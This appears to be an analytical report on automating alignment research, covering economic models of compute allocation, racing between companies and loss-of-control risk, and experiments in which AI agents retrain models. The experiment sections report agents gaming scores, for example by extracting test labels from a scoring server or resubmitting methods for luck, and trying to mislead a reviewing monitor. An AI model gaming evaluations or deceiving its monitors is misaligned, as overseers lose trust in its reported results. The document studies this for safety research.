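AI can contribute more to research by learning to do more kinds of task or by doing the same tasks with less compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows that a lasting acceleration needs both. With efficiency gains alone, the tasks that people still have to do limit progress. If AI only learns new tasks, a company has to spread the same chips over more of them, and its total supply of AI labour does not grow.

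Tadepalli used the length of software and research tasks that AI agents can complete to estimate how fast AI is taking over work. In his baseline, each time that length doubles, AI can take over about 60% of the work that still requires people, which is more than three times the rate needed for an acceleration. Efficiency is much closer to its threshold. Its estimated return is 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52, and a return below 1 is too low. When he drew all the inputs at random from ranges that span the published evidence, the automation and efficiency conditions both held in 49% of cases. He cautions that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

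The model omits experimental compute, and a shortage of it could stop an acceleration even where both conditions hold. The estimate for new tasks may also be weak evidence about alignment. It comes from 96 tasks with measured completion times, and it assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none longer. But deciding whether an experiment on a small model is evidence about a much larger one may take an expert an afternoon and still be harder to automate than a month of programming.

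### Does alignment research need less compute?

A field that needs little compute gains more from additional AI labour. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1 in both fields, but compute has a weight of 0.25 in alignment research and 0.75 in capability research. If labour in each field grows a hundredfold and compute stays fixed, alignment output rises 32-fold and capability output only 3.2-fold. Even if alignment labour grew only fiftyfold, alignment output would rise about 19-fold. The advantage is smaller with an elasticity of 0.5, where hundredfold growth in labour raises alignment output 3.9-fold and capability output 1.3-fold.

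People who expect this advantage point out that many alignment projects today test existing models or train small ones, and few approach the cost of training a frontier model. Some alignment research is purely theoretical, such as a mathematical account of when one AI system can reliably supervise another, and needs no experiments. Purely theoretical work seems less likely to improve capability. If they are right, a company could give alignment research a small share of its resources and still see it grow faster than capability research.

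Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is the main counterexample. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, researchers at Anthropic extracted millions of "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts, from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's models. They thought finding all the features would take much more compute than training the model had. Anthropic has also argued that safety researchers need to work on frontier models, which implies that their experiments will need more compute as models grow.

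Low current spending on compute also doesn't show that researchers would have little use for more, because those with few chips choose projects that need few. Once AI labour is abundant, the projects that need little compute will run out first. Theory uses compute too, because an AI system working on a proof has to run inference. Whitfill and Wu's data cover whole companies, so they cannot show whether alignment has a different elasticity or a different weight on compute. Alignment's advantage is plausible for theory and for tests on small models, but doubtful for any method that has to examine a frontier model in detail.

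### Is alignment research harder to automate?

The weights in these examples assume that AI labour is equally good at both kinds of research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, gives reasons to doubt this. It separates crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Writing code for an experiment is crisp, but deciding what the experiment implies about a future model is fuzzy, and people may be systematically bad at it. Capability researchers can train a model, test it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model would do serious harm if it had the chance, which they can't safely test directly. They have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal.

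Training AI systems to do fuzzy tasks is difficult for the same reason. If human reviewers reward work that looks right, a system learns to produce work that looks right to them. A comment on Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that capability research ultimately has objective measures such as revenue, and that developers can recover from a failure and try again. Alignment research, by contrast, depends on fallible human judgement, and one failure could be permanent. If so, capability research may be easier to automate, even if people try hard to automate alignment research.

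Many parts of alignment research are well defined. AI systems can already search for inputs that make a model misbehave, build test environments and improve a training method against a score. The agents in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* did well on such problems, but the paper warns that its results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. AI could therefore speed up a large part of alignment research while barely affecting the part needed to decide whether a model is safe to release.

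The position paper *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) disputes a stronger hope that a lack of capable researchers is what limits alignment research, so its productivity will rise along with the risks as AI becomes more capable. Some forecasters have used this idea to predict that most alignment work will happen within a period of 6 to 12 months. If something other than intelligence limits the work, better AI researchers might not produce such a burst of progress.

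Chan and colleagues, in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, say it is unclear whether AI raises productivity by different amounts in safety teams and other teams. They recommend that companies find out, starting with staff surveys and separate tests of how well AI does safety research and other research. Data on this would be fairly easy to collect.

### Human checking as a bottleneck

The time people spend checking results could limit how much AI speeds up alignment research, even if AI did most of the work well. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which people spend 80 doing the research and 20 checking it. If AI does the research ten times as fast, the project takes 28 hours, so it finishes about 3.6 times as fast. If AI does the research instantly, the checking still takes 20 hours, so the project cannot go more than five times as fast as long as that fifth of the work must stay at human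 speed.

Tadepalli's model gives the same limit when every task is indispensable (an elasticity of zero between tasks). The limit is higher if extra work on the automated tasks can partly make up for scarce human work. With his baseline elasticity of 0.61, and people still doing a fifth of the tasks, unlimited AI labour could raise output about 62-fold, while an AI workforce equivalent to 100 times the human staff would raise it about 32-fold.

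Which limit applies to alignment depends on what the human work is for. If people only suggest promising ideas, many AI-run experiments might replace some of their suggestions. If a company requires a person to confirm each result before acting on it, more unchecked results can't replace that confirmation, and the limit is close to five.

The share of human work could also change. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that errors in AI research will be harder to find than errors in human research. AI systems may make mistakes that no person would make, and training them for human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers tend to miss. If checking the project above took 30 hours instead of 20, the limit would fall from 5 to about 3.3. Reviewers with much more work to check may also be tempted to rush.

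Additional studies may add little evidence if they share the same flaw. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that a scheming model is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and that assumption has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 20%. Copies of one AI model share their training and so may share blind spots, which makes this problem worse than it is among human researchers. Weighing the studies together requires working out how they depend on one another, which is itself a fuzzy task.

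AI can reduce the amount of checking people do. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents leave detailed logs of their work, and that companies can monitor the agents continuously, which few employees would accept. They add that automating routine tasks frees researchers to spend more time on oversight. A computer can check a formal proof, although a person still has to decide whether the theorem establishes anything useful about a real model. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could examine closely. It also discusses splitting a difficult judgement into easier ones, but warns that existing methods cannot combine these judgements well when the evidence overlaps.

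Such methods could matter more than faster AI researchers. In the simple example, once AI does the research ten times as fast, making it a hundred times as fast only raises the overall speed-up from 3.6 to 4.8. Halving the checking time instead raises it to 5.6. Hiring and training more reviewers would help too, since twice as many could check twice as many projects. A company in a hurry could also check less. Its alignment research would then appear to move faster, but more of its errors would go unnoticed.

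## Models of allocation: how competing companies divide computing power between safety and capability

In *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?* (April 2025), Michael Dickens expresses doubts about the second step of companies' two-step safety plans. A company first develops AI that can do AI research but can't yet threaten humanity. It then uses that AI to speed up alignment research, ideally by enough to solve every remaining alignment problem. Dickens calls this "alignment bootstrapping".

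### Human researchers as a guide to AI researchers

Companies already have human-level researchers, their human employees, and assign most of them to capability. If that makes sense to the companies now, Dickens sees no reason for them to treat AI researchers differently. Companies often say that they have to keep up with rivals, and they could still say so when one of them reaches human-level AI, because the next company would be at most a few months behind. They might answer that today's models are not dangerous and that they will change priorities when models are. Dickens would find this more convincing if they were already being careful.

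Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that a constant 5% share might be enough, because the labour it provides improves as the AI systems do. If AI makes both alignment and capability research ten times as fast, a company with a constant share does ten times as much alignment research each month but passes through each level of capability in a tenth of the time. It therefore does the same amount of alignment research per advance in capability as before.

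Greenblatt's reply holds only if companies keep the share steady as competition intensifies. It also depends on either today's amount of alignment research per capability advance being enough, or AI helping alignment more than capability, for instance because capability research runs short of compute. Dickens agreed that 5% might be enough but thought it probably wouldn't be, and expected capability to outpace alignment. Greenblatt thought that pausing capability research for a few years at roughly human level would help enormously, but that companies were unlikely to do it. They therefore disagree mainly about how hard alignment is, and much less about what companies will do.

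Another commenter questioned the steady 5%, arguing that companies may pay for alignment only where misalignment is holding back their products or their capability research. They would fix a model that ignores instructions, because customers would complain, but might spend very little on a model that passes every test and could still turn against its developers later. Others were more hopeful about commercial motives, pointing out that businesses badly want models that resist hidden instructions in the text they read, and that work on this overlaps with alignment research.

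### A model of the takeoff period

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how a frontier company could divide its compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research. The model covers the takeoff period, the time between AI that automates software engineering and AI that surpasses top experts in nearly every field. Gan asks how a regulator should set the three shares to minimise the chance that humans permanently lose control of AI.

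Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. If K is the company's total compute and x is the share it gives to capability research, then

**capability progress per month = φ(F) · √(x · K)**

φ(F) measures how much the company's current model helps with research. Gan assumes that this help makes research ten times as fast by the end of the period. The square root means that four times the compute only doubles the speed.

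Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which makes every later model less dangerous:

**hazard per month = [h(F) + k(F) · capability progress per month] · e^(−S)**

Here h is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, and k is the danger of training a more capable one. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard at every later level of capability. Slower development gives safety researchers more time to build knowledge before models reach each level, but it leaves people exposed to each model for longer.

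Growth in compute shortens the delay caused by giving capability research a smaller share of that compute. If compute doubles every six months, research speed, which is proportional to the square root of compute, doubles every year. After t months at the usual share, the company's accumulated research is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1, which is 1.83 after 18 months. Halving the share for capability research divides its speed by √2. To accumulate the same total, 2^(t/12) − 1 has to reach 1.83 × √2, or about 2.59, which takes 22.1 months. Halving capability compute therefore delays the end of the takeoff period by 4.1 months, compared with 7.5 months if compute did not grow.

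Most of the inputs are judgements or assumptions. Several come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has proposed ways to slow frontier development.

| Input | Baseline value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Chance of catastrophe if the government caps each company's risk | 40% | AI Futures Project's judgement, which Gan treats as the effect of a 12-month pause |
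| Longest delay before a rival catches up | 12 months | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Growth of compute | Doubles every 6 months | Illustrative |
| Compute for capability, safety and customers | 50%, 5% and 45% | Assumed |
| Effect of better AI on capability research | 10 times as fast by the end | Assumed |
| Effect of better AI on safety research | None | Assumed |

Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match the fall from 75% to 40%. With that value, a month of safety research at the usual 5% share removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan also reports results for a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which is still above the survey medians that Jones cites. The baseline assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, perhaps because the final AI system helps align its successors.

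### What a constant share achieves

At full speed, the company in this model does what Greenblatt described and keeps its safety share at 5%. Gan chose the inputs to produce the resulting 75% risk, so it is not evidence against Greenblatt. The difference in research speed matters more. Over the 18 months, better AI and more compute make capability research 28 times as fast, while safety research does not speed up at all. A 5% share adds as much safety knowledge in the last month as in the first, even though it amounts to eight times as much compute by then.

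The baseline therefore leaves out the premise that Greenblatt's reply depends on. If better AI also made safety research ten times as productive by the end, with no other change to the equations, the risk at full speed would fall from 75% to about 41%. That is a larger reduction than Gan gets from reallocating compute at the baseline budget. Whether a constant share is enough depends heavily on how much AI speeds up safety research, which nobody has measured for the systems in question.

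In Gan's model, doubling the share of compute devoted to safety from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because the company learns by studying the models it has released, and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share.

### Who gives up the compute

More compute for safety has to come from serving customers or from capability research. Taking it from serving customers leaves development on schedule. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it delays better models for customers. It also delays the end of capability research, when that compute would become available for other uses.

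Gan compares the options by limiting the services that customers can lose. In the baseline, the limit is 11.5% of what they would have received during the takeoff period. If customers give up a constant share of compute within this limit, safety's share rises to 14.8% and the risk falls from 75% to 58%.

Starting from that allocation, Gan asks where one more unit of safety compute should come from. Taking it from capability research reduces hazard by 25% more than taking it from customers. But if customers could use all the compute released at the end of the takeoff period, they would lose a lot when slower capability research delayed that release, and taking the unit from customers would be better. If they couldn't use any of it, taking the unit from capability research would be better. The two options are equally good when customers can use 63.5% of the company's compute after the takeoff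 period.

This threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If capability research starts with more than 64% of compute, cutting it loses less value, however much compute customers could use later. Gan's valuation of services matters even more. The baseline values services by their square root, so doubling them raises their value by 41%. If doubling them raised their value by only 19%, taking compute from capability research would again lose less value in every case. Gan describes this valuation as a choice, not an estimate.

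### Whether to spend early or late

When customers give up the compute, Gan finds that the company should do more of its safety research early. The best such plan Gan tested gives safety research more than a third of all compute at first and cuts that share to 5% by the time capability is halfway to its final level. Customers lose no more than under the constant 14.8% share, but the risk falls to 51% instead of 58%. If the risk at full speed is 25%, this kind of plan lowers it to 14%.

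Safety knowledge gained early is valuable because it protects against all the danger that follows, while little danger remains near the end. Early safety research also takes less away from customers, because a given share of compute is fewer chips at the start and the models running on those chips are less useful.

Late spending can be better if safety research becomes much more productive as models improve. At the point where the company increases safety's share relative to customers', productivity must be growing by more than 5.5% a month. If productivity rises steadily with capability, it must rise more than 3.2-fold over the takeoff period, so a threefold rise never reverses Gan's result. Even a rise above 3.2-fold may not be enough, because the gain from waiting must also outweigh the loss from having less danger left to prevent.

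The case for spending early also assumes that learning depends on the share of compute given to safety, not on the number of chips. If the part of safety research that uses compute grew with the square root of the company's total compute, growth in compute would no longer favour early spending, though the declining amount of danger still would.

In growth theory, richer people value extra consumption less and their safety more, which is a reason to spend on safety later. Gan's baseline omits this effect by weighting services equally at every date, apart from a 3% annual discount. Its square-root valuation corresponds to γ = 0.5 in the growth models, where safety's share rises with income only if γ is above 1. When γ is 1 or more, growth in services no longer makes customers' compute more valuable over time, which pushes safety spending later, while the declining danger still pushes it earlier.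 Gan finds no general rule for which effect is stronger, because the result also depends on how the customers' share changes.

A society that cares more about safety might also accept a larger loss of services, which changes where the compute for safety should come from. The less compute customers have left, the more it hurts them to lose another unit. Once the accepted loss exceeds about 30% of services, slowing capability research does less harm than taking more compute from customers, even if customers could use everything the research releases later. If society accepts a loss of up to 69%, the best plan that slows capability research has a risk of 21%, compared with 30% for the best plan that takes compute only from customers.

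### Deciding before anyone knows how well safety research works

All these results assume that the productivity of safety research is known. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines what a regulator can guarantee without knowing it. The regulator wants to keep the hazard below about 5% a month across three companies and to delay no level of capability by more than 12 months. The AI Futures Project has proposed a similar limit on the hazard, giving 1% a month per company as an example.

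Without any safety knowledge, the danger of using the final model would be about 57 times the limit. Safety research would have to halve that danger 5.8 times to reach the limit. If all compute went to safety research at the baseline productivity, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the total would be 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 for development and 12 for delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet both the danger limit and the deadline.

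A workable plan needs somewhat more, because the company also has to develop its models. In Gan's plan, the company devotes all its compute to safety research for a year and then follows its original development schedule. Compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only 12.5% of it instead of 50%, leaving the rest for safety research. This works if productivity is at least 69% of the baseline. At that productivity the chance of catastrophe is 8%, but customers receive nothing for 30 months. If the company instead returned to a constant 5% safety share after the first year, productivity would have to be 8% above the baseline, so that plan is not enough in this scenario.

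The plan also depends on early discoveries remaining useful for later models. Gan tests this with a 12-month pause in which compute moves from capability research to safety research. In the baseline, the pause works best at the start and lowers the risk from 75% to 15%. Starting immediately remains best if later models make safety research three times as productive. If half of the early knowledge also loses its value by the end, the best time to start is after about nine months. The pause then lowers the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate start.

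Overlap between safety and capability research also makes it harder to choose a constant division of compute. In the allocation paper, Gan looks for one that performs well across 13 versions of how safety research might work. When safety research does not advance capability, the chosen division comes within 0.3 percentage points of the best one. When it does, the gap can reach 5.9 points with the baseline budget, even if customers can use all the released compute. Safety research then causes less delay than the regulator expected, so the regulator could have assigned more compute to it.

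### What rivalry does to the pace of development

In the models discussed so far, one company follows a rule that a regulator sets. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that each choose their own speed. The company that gains commercial leadership wins a prize, and a company that arrives earlier is more likely to win it. A catastrophe caused by any one company destroys the value of all three.

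A company will accept another month of delay if the delay removes enough hazard. With N companies, the smallest reduction in cumulative hazard that persuades a company to wait is

**N · r + κ · (N − 1) · π**

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The discount rate is 0.25% a month. Each of the three companies counts only its own third of the losses it could cause, so it needs three times that reduction, or 0.75%. The prize adds another 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3%. If a common rule slowed every company equally, nobody would lose ground, and a reduction of 0.25% would be enough to justify the delay.

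| Situation | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Restraint by one company helps much less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its capability research to 0.06% of compute, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the common rule would bring.

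Gan assumed that racing companies spend 50% of their compute on capability research and then worked out how strong the prize would have to be to make them do so, so these numbers are not evidence that real companies race this hard. With a takeoff period shorter than about 13 months, or a full-speed risk below about 12%, no prize in the model would make companies spend that much. When the full-speed risk is 25%, the common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The 69-month figure also depends on compute doubling every six months throughout, which would multiply it almost 3,000-fold while companies use nearly none of it for capability research.

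The model also cannot show whether rivalry reduces safety's share of compute, because Gan fixes that share at 5%. It does show how companies might respond if someone else raised it. If every company devoted 25% of its compute to safety and capability research stayed at 50%, the risk would be about 46%. But safer models make speed less dangerous, so the companies increase capability research to 75% of compute, and the risk is 54%. Faster development cancels about a quarter of the reduction in risk, so a rule that sets only the safety share would achieve less than it appears to.

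If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so none would have a reason to race. Gan finds that all of them would then slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies would publish some findings late or withhold others, and foreign rivals could use what they did publish.

### How much time researchers have with each model

Racing also affects how long researchers can work with one generation of AI before the next arrives. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a race would make technical safety research less likely to succeed. It also argues that racing is not in even the likely winner's interest, because a race raises the chance of disasters that would harm the winner too, such as a loss of control or a war to stop a rival. For this reason, the paper disputes that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing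 whatever the other does, as people who favour racing often describe it. It adds that each side's choice influences the other's, so neither should treat a race as inevitable.

A serious counterargument in the paper is that alignment research may depend on having more capable models, both to study and to use as researchers. Results from weak models may not apply to strong ones, so slowing AI development could also slow alignment research. If so, extra time is worth much less before the relevant models exist than afterwards.

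Under Gan's equations, researchers could have little time with the most capable models. At full speed, the company passes through the upper half of the capability range in about three months. If it halves its capability compute, it reaches the top of the range 4.1 months later, but 3.7 of those months are spent in the lower half. Even cutting capability research from 50% to 7.7% of compute, which delays the end by a year, adds less than a month in the upper half, because by then better AI and more compute have made research very fast.

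A steady slowdown therefore mostly gives researchers more time with weaker models. This helps a lot in Gan's baseline, where all safety knowledge carries over to later models. It would help much less if the important problems appeared only in the most capable models. Companies would then need to slow down sharply near the end, when a rival's lead would be most valuable and each month of waiting would be most dangerous.

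### Safety that business customers pay for

Competition can also increase safety investment. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses. Travel agencies, for example, might use the provider's model to answer customers' questions. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the agency and the provider can reduce such accidents by collecting more data for safety training.

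The businesses invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A business with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take sales from its competitors, and it ignores their losses when it decides how much to invest. Suppose five businesses sell fairly close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), and doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents. If the businesses do some safety training of their own, the formulas imply about 50% more safety data than the industry would choose collectively.

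The provider has a weaker incentive to invest in safety. Its safety training benefits every business that uses the model, but it negotiates fees with each one separately and receives only part of the value it creates. It may therefore invest too little, even when the businesses would collectively gain by paying it to do more. More competition can also reduce total investment in safety, because it lowers each business's profits and with them the return on safety.

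In Tsoy's model, minimum safety standards never reduce total investment, though very strict ones could make businesses stop using the AI model or drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies can raise investment without lowering profits, but they cost public money.

Tsoy's results cover ordinary accidents that become less frequent with more training data and explicitly exclude catastrophic risks. They support the view that companies will pay for alignment where misalignment hurts their products. A business has no similar reason to pay for research on whether a model that serves it well would resist its developers' control in some future situation. If the model did resist, most of the harm would fall on people outside the market.

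## Experiments in which AI systems do alignment research

Gan's results depend heavily on how much AI speeds up alignment research, and the baseline assumes no speedup. Two studies from Anthropic's research fellowship, published in April and August 2026, offer some direct evidence. In both, the best methods from teams of automated researchers scored well above the human researchers' methods. But a computer could score every attempt in these studies, which is not true of much alignment research.

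### Learning from a weaker teacher

People who train an AI system more capable than themselves will sometimes give it wrong feedback. Researchers can study this problem with two existing models, an approach called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model stands in for the human teacher and labels a set of training examples, making some mistakes. A stronger model then learns from those labels. If it imitates its teacher perfectly, it learns the mistakes too, so researchers look for training methods that help the student draw on its own knowledge and outperform its teacher. The usual measure of success is

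**performance gap recovered = (student's score with the teacher's labels − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)**

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of test questions right, and the student would get 80% after training on correct labels. A method that brings the student to 70% recovers half the gap, for a score of 0.5.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two open-weight models, a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 0.23.

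They then gave the same problem to nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent could write code and train models in an isolated workspace. The agents posted findings to a shared forum, reused one another's code and sent their predictions to a server that returned a score. After five days and 800 combined agent-hours, their best method reached 0.97. In the example above, the student would go from 60% to 64.6% with the human result and to 79.4% with the agents' result. The agents' work cost about $18,000 in model use and computing, or $22 per agent-hour.

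Many of the agents' ideas were fairly simple. One method checked, among other things, whether the teacher had given the same label to examples that the student represented internally in similar ways. It then trained the student only on the half of the examples whose labels seemed most reliable, and scored 0.75. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them.

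Each agent began with a different but vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these suggestions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas but still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers. In trial runs, making the agents follow a fixed sequence of steps made them less effective, because they rushed into full experiments instead of first testing an idea on a small scale.

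The comparison with humans somewhat favors the agents. The two researchers spent a week tuning existing methods, whereas the agents had 800 hours and could invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods. Some of the 0.97 may therefore reflect choices that happened to suit those test questions.

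### Testing the methods on other problems

Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to two new tasks, judging whether answers to mathematics problems were right and whether computer programs worked. They adjusted the settings but not the methods. The best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, still about twice the human result. The other scored 0.75 in mathematics but worsened performance in coding. It relied on the guesses the student made before training, which were much poorer for code.

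Next, Wen and colleagues tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report describes one that had scored 0.78 on the original task. The method that scored 0.97 may therefore be untested at that scale. Wen and colleagues tried only the simplest way of asking the larger model which answer was better, and they suspect that this failed to get useful judgements from it. They also conclude that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

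The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, the most common answer was usually right, so one agent ignored the teacher and chose that answer. In coding, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Others repeated the training many times and kept the luckiest result, or used the server's scores to work out the correct labels for individual test questions. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of this. They disqualified the cheating they found, but the agents kept finding new tricks after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

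### Fixing ten alignment failures

The August study used a more practical task and stronger protection against cheating. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that already had public benchmarks. For each one, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small open-weight model (2 to 7 billion parameters) to misbehave less.

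Other agents first surveyed the research literature. The five agents then worked in repeated cycles for up to 48 hours. In each cycle, an agent proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. A monitoring model checked the code against the rules, which prohibited using benchmark questions or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored it.

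The score measured how much of the gap between the model's original performance and a perfect result the method closed. If a model behaved well in 40% of tests before training and 85% afterwards, the method closed 75% of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. Closing 80%, 80% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks gives a combined score of about 50%, compared with the 60% that an ordinary average would give. If the method makes no improvement on even one benchmark, the combined score is zero.

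| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in text it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that is disguised to get past its safeguards | 67% |
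| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

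Chen and colleagues hid one further benchmark for each failure from the agents, and the top method improved on the original model in all ten. Selected methods also worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. The researchers also tested the retrained models with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations that might provoke misbehaviour and another rates the response. The retrained models did better in almost every case. When agents worked towards a single benchmark instead of several, their improvements did not carry over to new tests.

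The agents' methods may have made the models less useful. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's scores for general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but they report in an appendix that this check could miss a fall of up to 11 to 13 percentage points, because each test had only a few hundred questions. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten selected methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The abstract of another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describes the methods as "largely preserving" general capability, where the original had "preserving".

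### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also implemented and tested 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked in technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. A team of agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

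On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, but a researcher able to see that result and try again might have fixed the problem. The agents' score, by contrast, was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They see it as supporting a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine those methods.

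A chart from Anthropic makes the difference between AI agents and human researchers look larger than it is. It shows agents closing 85% of the gap on deception and humans closing 20%. But the 85% is an average of the best methods from several runs, each chosen from many attempts, while the 20% is an average of all six human proposals. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

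Agents were much cheaper, though. Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, compared with up to $1,200 for the eight hours a person could spend on one idea. The $4 covers only running Claude, not training. About 150 half-hour training runs would add some 75 hours on a single chip, plus scoring time. The $22 in the April study included training costs, so the two prices do not show that agents became cheaper between April and August.

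To find out whether agents needed human direction, Chen and colleagues ran 30 more searches that each began with one of the human ideas and 30 in which the agents chose their own starting point. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents on the same team different human ideas did not help either. The August agents began with a survey of existing research, which may explain the apparent conflict with the April study, where different starting points helped a great deal. When Chen and colleagues removed this survey in a test on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although they ran each version only once.

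The agents were therefore still using human ideas, though no researcher had chosen them for the agents. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods they proposed were based on the same published technique, which trains a model on its own answers that resist the user's mistaken belief. The results suggest that agents can select and improve known methods without an expert's guidance. They are much weaker evidence that agents could make progress on a problem with little existing research.

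### Cheating and the step to stronger models

Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to check all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, for cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping that random variation would raise its score. Ten involved training data that imitated the benchmarks, and in eight an agent tried to mislead the model that reviewed proposals. Some attempts fell into more than one category. None of the 39 became the selected method for any failure.

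The true rate could be higher, because the same model both did the research and checked it for cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, since Opus 4.8 tends to reveal its intentions in its reasoning, but warns that later models may not. Still, 2.4% is low enough for people to investigate every suspicious case. The eight attempts to mislead the reviewer are more worrying than the repeated submissions, because a similar attempt on a problem without a reliable score might succeed.

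In another experiment, Chen and colleagues used an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 to try to align a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent could create training data but not new training methods. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap across the ten failures, using about 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

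This experiment is closer to what a frontier company would need than one on a small model, but it was an easy case in some respects. The two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the early version had already had some alignment training. The agent was also trying to raise the early version's Petri score, which Chen and colleagues also used to compare the result with the released model. They did not test whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks, which a company would need to know before relying on it.

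### How well AI systems do other research

Tests of general research skill help show whether the agents succeeded because they were good researchers or because the problems suited them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models choose experiments and learn from the results. A model designed experiments for eight AI research tasks, and a separate coding agent carried them out, which kept programming skill from affecting the comparison. The 24 human experts used the same coding agent and had the same limit of 40 hours on one chip.

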